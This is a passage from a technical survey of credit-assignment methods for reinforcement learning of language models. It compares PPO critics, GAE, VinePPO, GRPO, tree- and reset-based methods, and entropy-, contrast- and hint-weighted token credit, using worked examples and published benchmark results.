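Here rₜ is any reward that arrives with the token, usually zero until the end. If the predictions are accurate and nothing outside the policy affects the text, δₜ is the token's advantage. Because predictions are seldom accurate, PPO usually adds in later errors as well, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each token. This is *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE):

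Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the estimate relies on the critic's next prediction. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V̂(sₜ), the final reward minus the predicted value. The table shows the credit for the first 17 × 24 rollout with a perfectly accurate critic, treating each step as one token.

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
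| 1. Good decomposition | +0.20 | +0.17 | +0.43 | +0.50 |
| 2. Filler | 0 | −0.06 | +0.24 | +0.30 |
| 3. Slip | −0.50 | −0.13 | +0.26 | +0.30 |
| 4. Slip caught | +0.70 | +0.75 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| 5. Answer | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

A small λ is best here, because with larger values the later recovery offsets the negative credit for the slip. If the critic is inaccurate, a large λ is better. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at every point until the reward arrives. With λ = 0, the first four steps get no credit and the last gets +0.5. More rollouts would not help, because the estimates for the earlier steps never use the outcome. With λ = 1, all five steps get +0.5, which is GRPO's uniform credit before scaling. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias.

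### Why critics fell out of favour

A critic for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 112 GB of GPU memory, including the data its optimiser stores. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested whether PPO's critic was accurate enough to justify this. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and sampled 256 continuations from each step to measure the step's true value. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of that value started low and rose to only 65 per cent. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than chance.

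The usual diagnostic, *explained variance*, did not reveal this. It measures the share of the variation in rewards that a critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. This may be because a critic can score well by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one in the same solution. The errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic has memorised the values of early steps, which resemble the training data, whereas later steps are more varied.

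Long reasoning adds further problems. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, traces some of them to the common practice of initialising the critic from a reward model. The reward model was trained to score complete responses and gives lower scores to unfinished text. The critic's predictions therefore tend to rise as a response gets longer, so tokens appear to make progress whatever they contain.

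The common setting of λ = 0.95 causes another problem. A reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in a token's estimate. In a response of 10,000 tokens, most tokens' credit therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions. If the same λ also sets the critic's training targets, the critic learns mainly from its own predictions. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning for models that handle images and text, notes that this significantly hampers the critic's learning.

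### Repairing the critic

Value-Calibrated PPO, proposed in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, first trains the critic on finished rollouts from a fixed policy, so that the critic starts with reasonable predictions. It also uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that they contain the actual outcome, and λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages.

VAPO keeps both changes and makes the policy's λ depend on the response length l:

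λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 0.5 and a response of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.9998, and the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.14. For long responses, this weight is close to e^(−1/α) regardless of length, so α controls how much the estimates depend on the critic.

On Qwen2.5-32B, VAPO scored 60.4 per cent on AIME 2024, about 10 points more than *DAPO* had reported for the same base model, while ordinary PPO scored about 5. The team saw no crashes in several runs. However, VAPO adds a loss that trains the model to imitate correct responses directly, so its lead over DAPO doesn't isolate the critic's contribution. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists the accuracy of the value function and how to adapt λ among the method's unsolved problems.

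*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that standard critics, which produce an estimate in one pass, are too limited to represent the value of a partial solution. In its method, Generative Actor-Critic, the critic writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate.

The benefit of a critic may also depend on how many rollouts go into each update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method by two numbers. The *alignment* c is the cosine similarity between the method's average update and the true policy gradient, so c is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction. The *noise scale* ν measures how much individual rollouts vary around that average. With B rollouts per update, the expected similarity to the true gradient is approximately

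c / √(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches reduce noise but can't raise the similarity above the alignment c. Suppose a biased critic gives PPO an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000. With 100 rollouts, the formula gives a similarity of 0.24 for PPO and 0.16 for GRPO. With 10,000 rollouts, the similarity is 0.76 for PPO and 0.85 for GRPO. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 4,300 rollouts.

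The experiments broadly followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B, PPO led at small batch sizes. GRPO overtook it at 1,024 rollouts per update when PPO relied heavily on its critic (α = 0.1). When PPO relied on the critic less (α = 1.5), GRPO drew level at 256 rollouts but did not overtake it. The critic was more useful in longer tasks. In a simulated pendulum task with α = 1.5, GRPO led at every batch size when episodes lasted 5 actions. With 25 actions, it needed 1,024 rollouts to lead, and with 200 actions it only drew level, at 65,536. For language-model agents working in a computer terminal, the two methods showed no difference at 2,048 rollouts, the largest batch tested, though each of those settings had only one training run.

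These results may overstate what an ordinary critic can do, because Wei and colleagues gave their critics information hidden from the policy. In the mathematics runs, the critic saw the reference answer and a worked solution. This information doesn't bias the gradient, since it exists before the policy writes anything, but it makes predicting success much easier.

### Moving the comparison to a later point

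GRPO estimates the value of a prompt by averaging the rewards of responses sampled from it. A trainer can estimate the value of a partial response the same way, by averaging the rewards of several responses that continue from it. Several methods do this without a critic, and they differ mainly in how they obtain those responses.

VinePPO generates the group on purpose. At each step of a rollout, the trainer feeds the text so far back to the policy and samples K continuations, nine by default. The estimated value is their average reward:

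V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

A step's credit is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step gets that credit. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values and updates the policy on the original rollouts alone. Math-Shepherd samples continuations in the same way to label data for a process reward model, but VinePPO uses the averages directly and needs no second model. The estimates are unbiased for any K if feeding the text back recreates the same situation, though Zhang cautions that it does not always do so exactly.

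These estimates can still be very noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the standard error of an average over nine continuations is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 9), or about 0.17. Credit is the difference between two such averages, so its error is even larger. The table gives the errors for the first 17 × 24 rollout.

| Step | True advantage | Standard error with nine continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Good decomposition | +0.2 | 0.23 |
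| 2. Filler | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3. Slip | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| 4. Slip caught | +0.7 | 0.17 |
| 5. Answer | +0.1 | 0.10 |

Nine continuations are enough to reliably detect the slip and its correction, but not the decomposition. The estimated credit for the decomposition is negative about 13 per cent of the time and exactly zero another 13 per cent. Reducing the standard error of a difference between two success rates near 0.5 to 0.05 would take about 200 continuations at each point. Even with nine, the estimates are much less noisy than uniform credit, under which the filler's weight had a standard deviation of 0.46. Some errors also offset one another. If the estimate after the decomposition is too high, the decomposition gets too much credit and the filler gets too little by the same amount.

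Kazemnejad and colleagues found that between 70 and 90 per cent of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, a higher share than the critic's. With nine continuations per estimate, such a high share is possible only because many true values are close to 0 or 1. When the true value is exactly 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, both more than 0.05 away. The high overall accuracy is therefore little evidence that the estimates are accurate at the uncertain points, where credit matters most.

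The training experiments used DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and the easier GSM8K. Every method started from the same fine-tuned models and trained on 64 rollouts per question. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO extensively and gave VinePPO the same settings, changing only the source of the advantages. They tuned GRPO and RLOO further to stabilise them. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, with a wider lead on MATH. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, which suggests it learned more from each problem it solved.

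With the larger model, VinePPO's updates took up to twice as long as PPO's, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time. With the smaller model, its updates took up to five times as long, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer updates and 3 times less time. Accuracy rose as K increased from 1 to 3 to 9. But the budget of 64 rollouts per question does not count the continuations. A ten-step solution needs about 90 of them when K is 9, and GRPO could have used the same computation for additional complete rollouts.

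### Segments and trees

Much of this sampling goes to steps that barely change the chance of success. When Kazemnejad and colleagues measured step advantages on MATH, most were close to zero. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO, 2025) therefore estimates values at fewer, better-chosen points. Its SPO-chain method divides a response into segments using *cutpoints*, tokens to which the policy gave low probability. It gives each segment one advantage, then uses a mask to concentrate the credit on the cutpoints.

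SPO-chain used the fewest samples of the versions compared, but had higher test accuracy than a version that divided responses at line breaks, as VinePPO does. Estimating a separate advantage for every token was only marginally better than estimating one for each segment. If most tokens leave the chance of success unchanged, there is little to gain from estimating their advantages separately.

SPO also has a tree-based version. In its 6-6-6 setting, the policy generates six opening segments, continues each in six ways, and then continues each of those in six ways. This produces 216 complete responses from 258 segments, whereas generating them separately would take 648. The average reward of the responses below a branching point estimates its value, and the responses can also serve as training data. However, responses that share an opening are less varied than independent ones.

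TEMPO, short for Tree-Estimated Mean Prefix Value for Policy Optimization, avoids extra sampling by using the overlaps that occur by chance in an ordinary GRPO group. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, merge the rollouts into a tree that branches wherever their tokens first differ. The value of each opening is the average reward of the rollouts that share it, and a token's advantage is

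Âᵢ,ₜ = [Rᵢ − mean(R) + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)] / std(R)

For example, if rollouts 1, 2 and 3 for 17 × 24 begin with the same decomposition, that opening has an estimated value of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the prompt. In rollout 1, the token that separates these three rollouts from the fourth gets (0.5 + 0.17)/0.5 = +1.33. If rollout 1 then separates from the other two, the estimated value rises to 1 and the separating token gets +1.67. Every other token in rollout 1 gets +1, including the slip and its correction if both come after the last separation.

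The formula therefore adds less information than it may seem to. As Sullivan and Koller showed, GRPO's sums already contain the average reward of every shared opening, so adding the tree term roughly counts a branching token's advantage twice. This puts more weight on the tokens where responses diverge, which may help training.

Tran and colleagues nevertheless found that TEMPO did better than GRPO. On MATH, Qwen3-1.7B scored 87.0 per cent with TEMPO, 82.4 with GRPO and 81.6 with PPO. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, it scored 59.2, 56.2 and 52.9 respectively. Qwen3-4B scored about 3 points higher with TEMPO than with GRPO on each benchmark. They didn't compare TEMPO with a version of GRPO that gave branching tokens more weight, which would have shown whether the tree values were responsible for the improvement.

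### Repeated situations in agent tasks

Rollouts for the same mathematics problem soon diverge and seldom contain identical text again, but agents often return to the same web page or room by different routes. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which groups all the actions that the rollouts took in the same state of the environment and compares what followed each one.

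To measure what followed, GiGPO uses a *discounted return*, which multiplies the final reward by a factor γ for each step that separates it from the action. It subtracts the average return of all the actions taken in that state, and may also divide by their standard deviation. The total advantage is

A = A(episode) + ω × A(step)

where the episode term is the ordinary comparison between whole rollouts and ω was 1 in the experiments.

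In an example from online shopping, one agent opens the wrong item on a results page, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. Another agent moves to the next page of results and never finds the item. If the discount factor γ is 0.95 and the purchase comes one step after the agent opens the right item, opening the right item has a return of 0.95, opening the wrong one has 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, and moving to the next page has 0. Subtracting their average of 0.60 gives +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. GiGPO ranks the three actions correctly, but it still gives the wrong click positive credit because the agent recovered from it. Without the discount, the two clicks would receive equal credit.

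In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, more than 65 per cent of the states occurred more than once in a group of eight rollouts. The table compares success rates (in per cent) in ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, averaged over three training runs. The GiGPO figures are for the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model | Task | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
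| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 51.5 | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

Removing either the episode term or the step term from GiGPO lowered performance considerably. Assigning credit within rollouts added very little computation on these tasks. Grouping the states and computing the step advantages took 0.54 seconds of an iteration of about 363 seconds, or 0.15 per cent. Feng and colleagues give the figure as under 0.002 per cent, apparently confusing a fraction with a percentage. When no state repeats, the step term is zero and the method reduces to GRPO.

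GiGPO's main weakness is how it decides what counts as the same state. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) argues that two visits to the same state can differ in how much of the task is already done. For example, an agent that has to put two cups in a cupboard may stand in the same kitchen before moving either cup and after moving one. Its chance of success differs between the two visits, and GiGPO would attribute some of that difference to the agent's next action.

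Matching can also be too strict. Exact matches are rare when observations are free text, so *STAPO* (2026) groups such observations by similarity and keeps exact matching for structured ones. Looser matching finds more comparisons but is more likely to compare agents that were in different situations.

### Restarting from an error

VinePPO samples continuations at every step and discards them. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead choose one point in a failed response, restart from there several times and train on the new continuations. The policy writes its reasoning as separate thoughts, so a restart always falls between two of them.

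For each prompt, the trainer samples rollouts until one fails. It sets this failure aside as the *seed* and collects a base group of four other rollouts from the prompt. It then cuts the seed at a chosen thought and samples four continuations of the text before the cut, which form the restarted group. The trainer computes each rollout's advantage within its own group, using GRPO's usual formula. It masks the tokens copied from the seed, so only the new text in the restarted group contributes to the update.

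Suppose the seed for 17 × 24 begins with the good decomposition and the filler, makes the slip and never corrects it. The trainer restarts just before the slip, and three of the four continuations succeed. Their rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each success gets +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. The decomposition receives no negative credit for the failure because it is part of the masked text. Credit within each continuation is still uniform, as in ordinary GRPO, but it covers only the text after the restart.

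The two versions of the method differ in where they restart. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a thought at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) prompts the policy to identify the first incorrect thought in a numbered list and restarts just before it. SRPO needs no separate judge, though a process reward model or another judge could identify the thought instead.

Samanta and colleagues support the choice of restarting point with a theorem about *conservative policy iteration*, an algorithm that Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced in 2002. The algorithm samples states that the policy visits, tries random actions in them, estimates the actions' Q-values, and moves the policy part of the way towards the actions that look best. Samanta and colleagues call a state *improvable* if some action there has an advantage of at least τ. If p is the share of visited states that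 are improvable, the samples needed for the guarantee are proportional to

1/(τ²p²) when sampling all visited states

1/τ² when sampling only improvable states

The second version therefore needs p² times as many samples as random sampling, where p is the fraction of states that are improvable. If a tenth of the states are improvable, it needs a hundredth as many. Its guaranteed improvement per update is 1/(2p) times that of random sampling, which is five times as large in this example but smaller when more than half of the states are improvable.

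The theorem assumes an oracle that correctly identifies improvable states. Finding such a state takes about 1/p queries to the oracle, which the sample count excludes because they should take little compute compared with rollouts. The theorem also covers a single update, not a whole training run.

SRPO replaces the oracle with the policy's guess at its first error, but the first error may not be where there is the most room for improvement. Just before the slip in 17 × 24, the chance of success is 0.7, so no next step can have an advantage above 0.3. Just after the slip, the chance is 0.2 and the correction has an advantage of 0.7. With τ = 0.5, only the state after the slip is improvable, yet SRPO restarts before it. This teaches the policy to avoid the mistake, whereas restarting after the slip would teach it to recover.

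Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad problems, using about eight rollouts per prompt for every method, and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best average on seven of the ten benchmarks with Qwen and on six with OLMo. The table gives some of the Qwen results in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
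|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 37.5 ± 2.9 | 39.3 ± 2.6 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |

None of the methods improved Qwen on olympiad mathematics, the subject of the training problems. The large gains came on science and commonsense questions, where scores also varied widely between runs. Better credit for mathematical steps doesn't obviously explain this pattern, and the benchmark scores alone can't rule out other causes, such as changes in how the model presents its answers.

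Random restarts (RRPO) account for much of the gain with Qwen, but they did badly with OLMo. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo averaged 56.9 per cent under RRPO (standard deviation 25.7), 72.3 under GRPO and 74.8 under SRPO. Samanta and colleagues judge RRPO about equal to GRPO overall. SPO's tree method was also close to GRPO on the Qwen benchmarks in the table.

The base group seems to matter too. Restarting from two points without any complete rollouts, or generating all eight continuations from one point, did worse than the even split on most benchmarks. Training only on continuations would not directly train the policy to start a solution.

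The results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, are easier to interpret. OLMo trained on 383 problems of medium difficulty, and its reward was the share of unit tests that its program passed. SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster and ended with a higher pass rate, while RRPO was about as fast as GRPO. The evaluation used the same problems with different unit tests, so it measures how quickly the model learned those problems rather than how well it would solve new ones.

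To see how well SRPO chose its restarting points, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 mark where each failed program first went wrong. Responses averaged about 17 thoughts. Roughly half of SRPO's restarts kept only text from before the error (a *clean prefix*), and the rest kept the error as well. At least one of four continuations succeeded for 28.7 per cent of the clean prefixes and 16.3 per cent of the others.

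Part of this gap may arise because errors are easier to find in easier problems. Restarting the same failed responses both before and after their errors would remove that difference. Even from clean prefixes, more than 70 per cent of the groups contained no successful continuation. With a reward of only 1 or 0, those groups would have added nothing to the update.

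## The case for using the model's own probabilities

Generating continuations takes a lot of compute, and they provide little information when they all fail. Getting the policy's own probabilities takes much less, because the trainer can keep the ones the policy computed while writing the response. The trainer can also feed a finished response back to the policy under a different prompt to get a new set of probabilities. This *replay* takes one pass over existing text, whereas a continuation takes a pass for each new token.

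Several methods use the model's own probabilities to divide a rollout's credit among its tokens. Most still use the outcome reward to decide whether the rollout succeeded, and change only how much each token counts in the update.

### Updating where the next token was uncertain

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. After the text s, it is

H(s) = −Σ π(y | s) × log π(y | s)

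where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y. If one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06. An even choice between two tokens gives log 2, or about 0.69.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and computed the entropy of its next-token distribution at more than a million positions. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of them and above 0.672 at a fifth. Words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose" tended to have high entropy, while word endings and pieces of code or formulas tended to have low entropy. The researchers call the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens* because the reasoning can branch there.

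They then trained models with *DAPO* but updated only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. With Qwen3-8B, this worked about as well as updating on every token. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 5.2 points higher on AIME 2024 and 4.8 higher on AIME 2025 than with full updates, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so 11 points is about three problems. Training only on the other 80% of tokens markedly lowered performance.

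The benefit may depend on model size. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried the forking-token rule on Qwen3-1.7B and found almost no gain. The model averaged 28.7 per cent over eight benchmarks with the rule, against 28.6 with GRPO.

Entropy depends on the text so far and not on which token the policy then draws. If w(s) is the weight that a rule gives to a position, the average update there is

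w(s) × Σ π(y | s) × A(s, y) × ∇log π(y | s)

The baseline cancels as before, so the update still favours the better tokens. Only the position's share of the update changes. Skipping a position does little harm if the policy is nearly certain and right. But if the policy gave the wrong digit in "17 × 4 = 58" a probability of 0.99, the entropy would be close to zero and the rule would exclude the token that needs correcting. *Beyond Entropy* makes a different criticism, that entropy can't distinguish useful uncertainty from harmful confusion.

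### Scoring one response under two prompts

Contrastive methods replay a response under a second prompt and look for the positions where the policy's predictions change. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, add an instruction to give a wrong answer. At each position they compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

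η(s) = Σ π(y | x, s) × log [π(y | x, s) / π(y | x⁻, s)]

Here s is the response so far, x is the original prompt and x⁻ is the prompt with the extra instruction. The raw divergences vary enormously, and the first token often has a very large one. GCPO therefore ranks the tokens within each response by divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies the response's advantage by each token's rank. The ranks average about one half, so this also roughly halves the response's total credit.

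Li and colleagues justify the contrast with Bayes' rule. If the ordinary prompt produces correct responses and the altered prompt produces incorrect ones, then

π(y | x) / π(y | x⁻) = constant × P(correct | x, y) / P(incorrect | x, y)

where y is now the whole response. The ratio would show how strongly the policy believes the response to be correct. But a policy that solves 17 × 24 only half the time doesn't produce only correct responses under the ordinary prompt, so the first assumption fails. The divergence also has no sign. It can be large where a token is typical of a right answer or typical of a wrong one, and GCPO leaves the direction of the update to the outcome.

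On five benchmarks that combine images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 55.1 per cent with GCPO and 52.7 with DAPO. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 68.1 with GCPO and 61.3 with DAPO. An earlier method, which hides part of the image in the second pass and keeps only the most affected tokens, averaged 54.7 and 67.0 on the same two models. Much of the gain over DAPO therefore doesn't depend on asking for a wrong answer.

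Tests on one of the benchmarks, MM12k, support this. Prompting for a wrong answer gave 83.1 per cent, the neutral prompt "Answer the question" gave 82.3, and *DAPO* gave 82.1. Scaling the divergences by their minimum and maximum instead of ranking them lowered the result to 62.5. The scaling method mattered far more than the choice between these two prompts.

*CoRT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast to rubrics. It replays a response with and without the rubric and uses the difference to weight the response's tokens.

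### Hints that the policy sees only in training

A rubric, a reference solution or a successful attempt at the same task can serve as *privileged context*, information that the policy doesn't have when it writes the response. *Self-distillation* uses the policy with this context as a teacher and trains the policy without it to predict the same tokens. *CRAFT* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes a version for agents that adds such a token-level loss to the reward for the whole rollout.

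The trainer can also turn the comparison into credit. For each token of a finished response, it computes the shift in log-probability that the hint causes:

Δₜ = log π(yₜ | hint, earlier text) − log π(yₜ | earlier text)

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Experience Twice*, let the policy write its own hints. It reads a group of rollouts for one task, without their rewards, and proposes four rubrics. A separate verifier model scores the rollouts on each rubric, and the trainer keeps the rubric whose scores agree best with the rewards. The method, Online Rubric Self-Distillation (ORSD), then adds the shift to the ordinary advantage:

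Âₜ = A + α × Δₜ

In ALFWorld, ORSD raised the success rate over GRPO by 12.1 percentage points with Qwen3-1.7B and by 3.4 with Qwen3-4B, using the same number of environment interactions. In WebShop, it beat the strongest baselines by 2.8 and 10.9 points.

TASPO, from Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, multiplies the advantage instead. An outside model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracts guidance from successful rollouts in the group and checks whether it applies to the rollout at hand. The trainer averages the shifts over the tokens of each action and subtracts the rollout's mean, which gives a relative support score d. The action's weight is then

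q = tanh(sign(A) × d / τ)

w = 1 + (ε/2) × (q − mean of q over the rollout)

The setting τ controls how sharply the weights respond to the scores. The weights average 1 and stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε below 1. The factor sign(A) ensures that a well-supported action gets more credit in a successful rollout and less blame in a failed one.

### Redistributing the credit for 17 × 24

Suppose a trainer replays the first rollout with a worked solution as the hint, and each of the five steps counts as one token. Uniform credit gives each step +0.5, for a total of 2.5. The replay could change this credit in several ways.

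Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, use a rule that keeps the total fixed. They measure a token's relevance q by how far the hint changes the whole next-token distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and set

w = (1 − β) + β × q / (mean of q over the response)

The table applies this rule with β = 0.5, TASPO's rule with τ = 1 and ε = 0.8, and ORSD's addition with α = 0.5. The relevance scores and shifts are invented.

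| Step | Relevance q | Shift Δ | Relevance weights | TASPO's weights | Shift added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good decomposition | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.50 | +0.53 | +0.60 |
| 2. Filler | 0.1 | 0 | +0.33 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 3. Slip | 0.6 | −2.0 | +0.75 | +0.29 | −0.50 |
| 4. Slip caught | 0.4 | +1.6 | +0.58 | +0.67 | +1.30 |
| 5. Answer | 0.1 | +0.2 | +0.33 | +0.53 | +0.60 |

Each of the last three columns adds up to 2.5, apart from rounding. The added shifts preserve the total only because they happen to add up to zero.

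Relevance weighting gives the slip the most credit of the five steps, because the rollout succeeded and the hint changes the prediction most at the slip. Over many rollouts, the same weight of 1.5 also multiplies the slip's blame in the four out of five that fail, so its average credit falls from −0.3 to −0.45, which is the right direction.

TASPO's rule cuts the slip's credit to +0.29 because the hint made the slip less likely. Like DRACO, TASPO still can't discourage the slip in this rollout. Adding the shift can change the sign of the slip's credit, and here it gives −0.50.

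Letting hints change the sign of the credit also means that a bad hint can reverse the checker's judgment. For example, a failed rollout might have an advantage of −0.5, and a misleading hint might raise the log-probability of its wrong answer by 1.6. Adding half of that increase to the advantage gives the wrong answer a credit of +0.3, so the update reinforces it. With TASPO's limit of ε = 0.8, the wrong answer would still get a credit of −0.1 or lower.

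### Refining the outcome or competing with it

Adding the shift gives the trainer a second objective. At any point in the text, averaging the added term over the policy's next tokens gives

Σ π(y | s) × Δ(y) × ∇log π(y | s) = −∇ KL(π without the hint ‖ π with the hint)

where the gradient leaves the hinted policy fixed. This is the gradient of self-distillation. The update pulls the policy towards what it would have written with the hint, whether or not that makes success more likely.

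Yang and colleagues argue for refining outcome credit instead of replacing it or adding a competing objective, because a change in likelihood shows how a hint would shift the policy's choices but not how to divide the advantage earned by the outcome. The hint may not apply to the agent's situation, and even a relevant hint can raise the likelihood of an action that makes no progress. Multiplying the advantages by bounded weights limits the effect of such errors. However, they acknowledge that this guarantees only that the advantages keep their signs and average, and the direction of the gradient can still change.

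In one ALFWorld comparison, Qwen2.5-3B succeeded on 28.1 per cent of tasks with self-distillation alone, 75.0 per cent with GRPO, 81.7 per cent with the two losses combined, and 87.9 per cent with TASPO. The quality of the guidance also mattered. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 76.9 per cent with a general description of the skill, 79.2 per cent with a randomly chosen successful rollout, and 86.3 per cent with TASPO's matched guidance. Giving each action a single weight, instead of weighting its tokens separately, raised the success rate from 79.7 to 86.3 per cent.

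These figures call for caution. The paper leaves the values of τ and ε blank, and its results table lists identical WebShop and question-answering scores for one baseline with two different models. The guidance comes from a model far larger than the policy, so the gain isn't due to the policy's own knowledge alone.

ORSD's results suggest that adding the shift can also work if α is small. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.01, so a hint that makes a token 20 times more likely raises its credit by only 0.03. In a group of eight with rewards of 1 and 0, the smallest nonzero advantage is about 0.35. Reversing its sign would take a shift of 35, which means changing the token's probability by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The correction can therefore determine the sign only when all the rewards are equal and the advantage is zero. In that case, the agreement between rubric scores and rewards is undefined,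 so the outcomes provide no evidence for the rubric. A gain of 12 points is surprisingly large for such a small correction.

### Unlikely tokens in successful responses

Lou and colleagues use the policy's probabilities to find tokens that probably don't deserve the credit they get. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in successful rollouts that Qwen3-1.7B produced during its first 50 GRPO updates. At each checkpoint, the marked passages contained 1,942 to 3,119 tokens, all of which GRPO was reinforcing.

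In one successful rollout, Qwen3-4B wrote broken formulas, some Korean text and the word "Daisy" before solving a geometry problem. GRPO gave every token in the rollout an advantage of 2.65, the value for the only success in a group of eight, so the stray tokens got as much credit as the solution.

Tail-Aware Credit Calibration (TACO) reduces positive credit for tokens that are much less likely than the policy's usual choices in the same context. For a token with probability p at a point with entropy H, the *tail risk* is

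r = log(α / p) − H

If r is positive and the rollout has a positive advantage, the token's weight is

w = 1 − λ × (1 − e^(−r))

All other tokens keep a weight of 1. The default settings are α = 0.01 and λ = 0.9. A token with probability 0.001 gets a weight of about 0.20 if the entropy is 0.1, because the policy put most of its probability on another token. If the entropy is 3, a token with the same probability keeps a weight of 1, because many tokens were plausible.

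The table gives average scores in per cent over six mathematics and two science benchmarks, from three training runs each.

| Model | GRPO | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 | 46.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 44.0 | 46.6 |

The best of the four other baselines reached 29.6 per cent on Qwen3-1.7B. When Lou and colleagues trained the two Qwen3 models for twice as long, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

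Ablations on Qwen3-1.7B show that the choice of tokens matters. Full TACO scored 31.7 per cent, compared with 29.8 using only the token's probability and 28.5 using only the entropy. Reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens by the same amounts gave 27.0, less than ordinary GRPO. Removing all positive credit from risky tokens gave 29.1, so it seems worth leaving the policy some chance to learn from rare tokens.

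The gains don't show that TACO finds errors. With α = 0.01, it never reduces the credit of a token with a probability above 0.01, so it would miss an error that the policy makes often. It also lowers the probability of harmless rare tokens. Suppose such a token appears equally often in successes, with an advantage of +1 and a weight of 0.2, and in failures, with an advantage of −1 and no reduction. Its average credit is (0.2 − 1)/2 = −0.4, although it has no effect on the result. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the policy less erratic. Lou and colleagues observed lower and steadier entropy with TACO than with the baselines.

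### Sending each reward to its own tokens

Many tasks have several rewards. A model that writes SQL queries may receive one reward for using the required format, another if the query runs and a third if the result is right. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) compares each reward separately within the group and then adds up the advantages, but it still gives every token in a response the same total.

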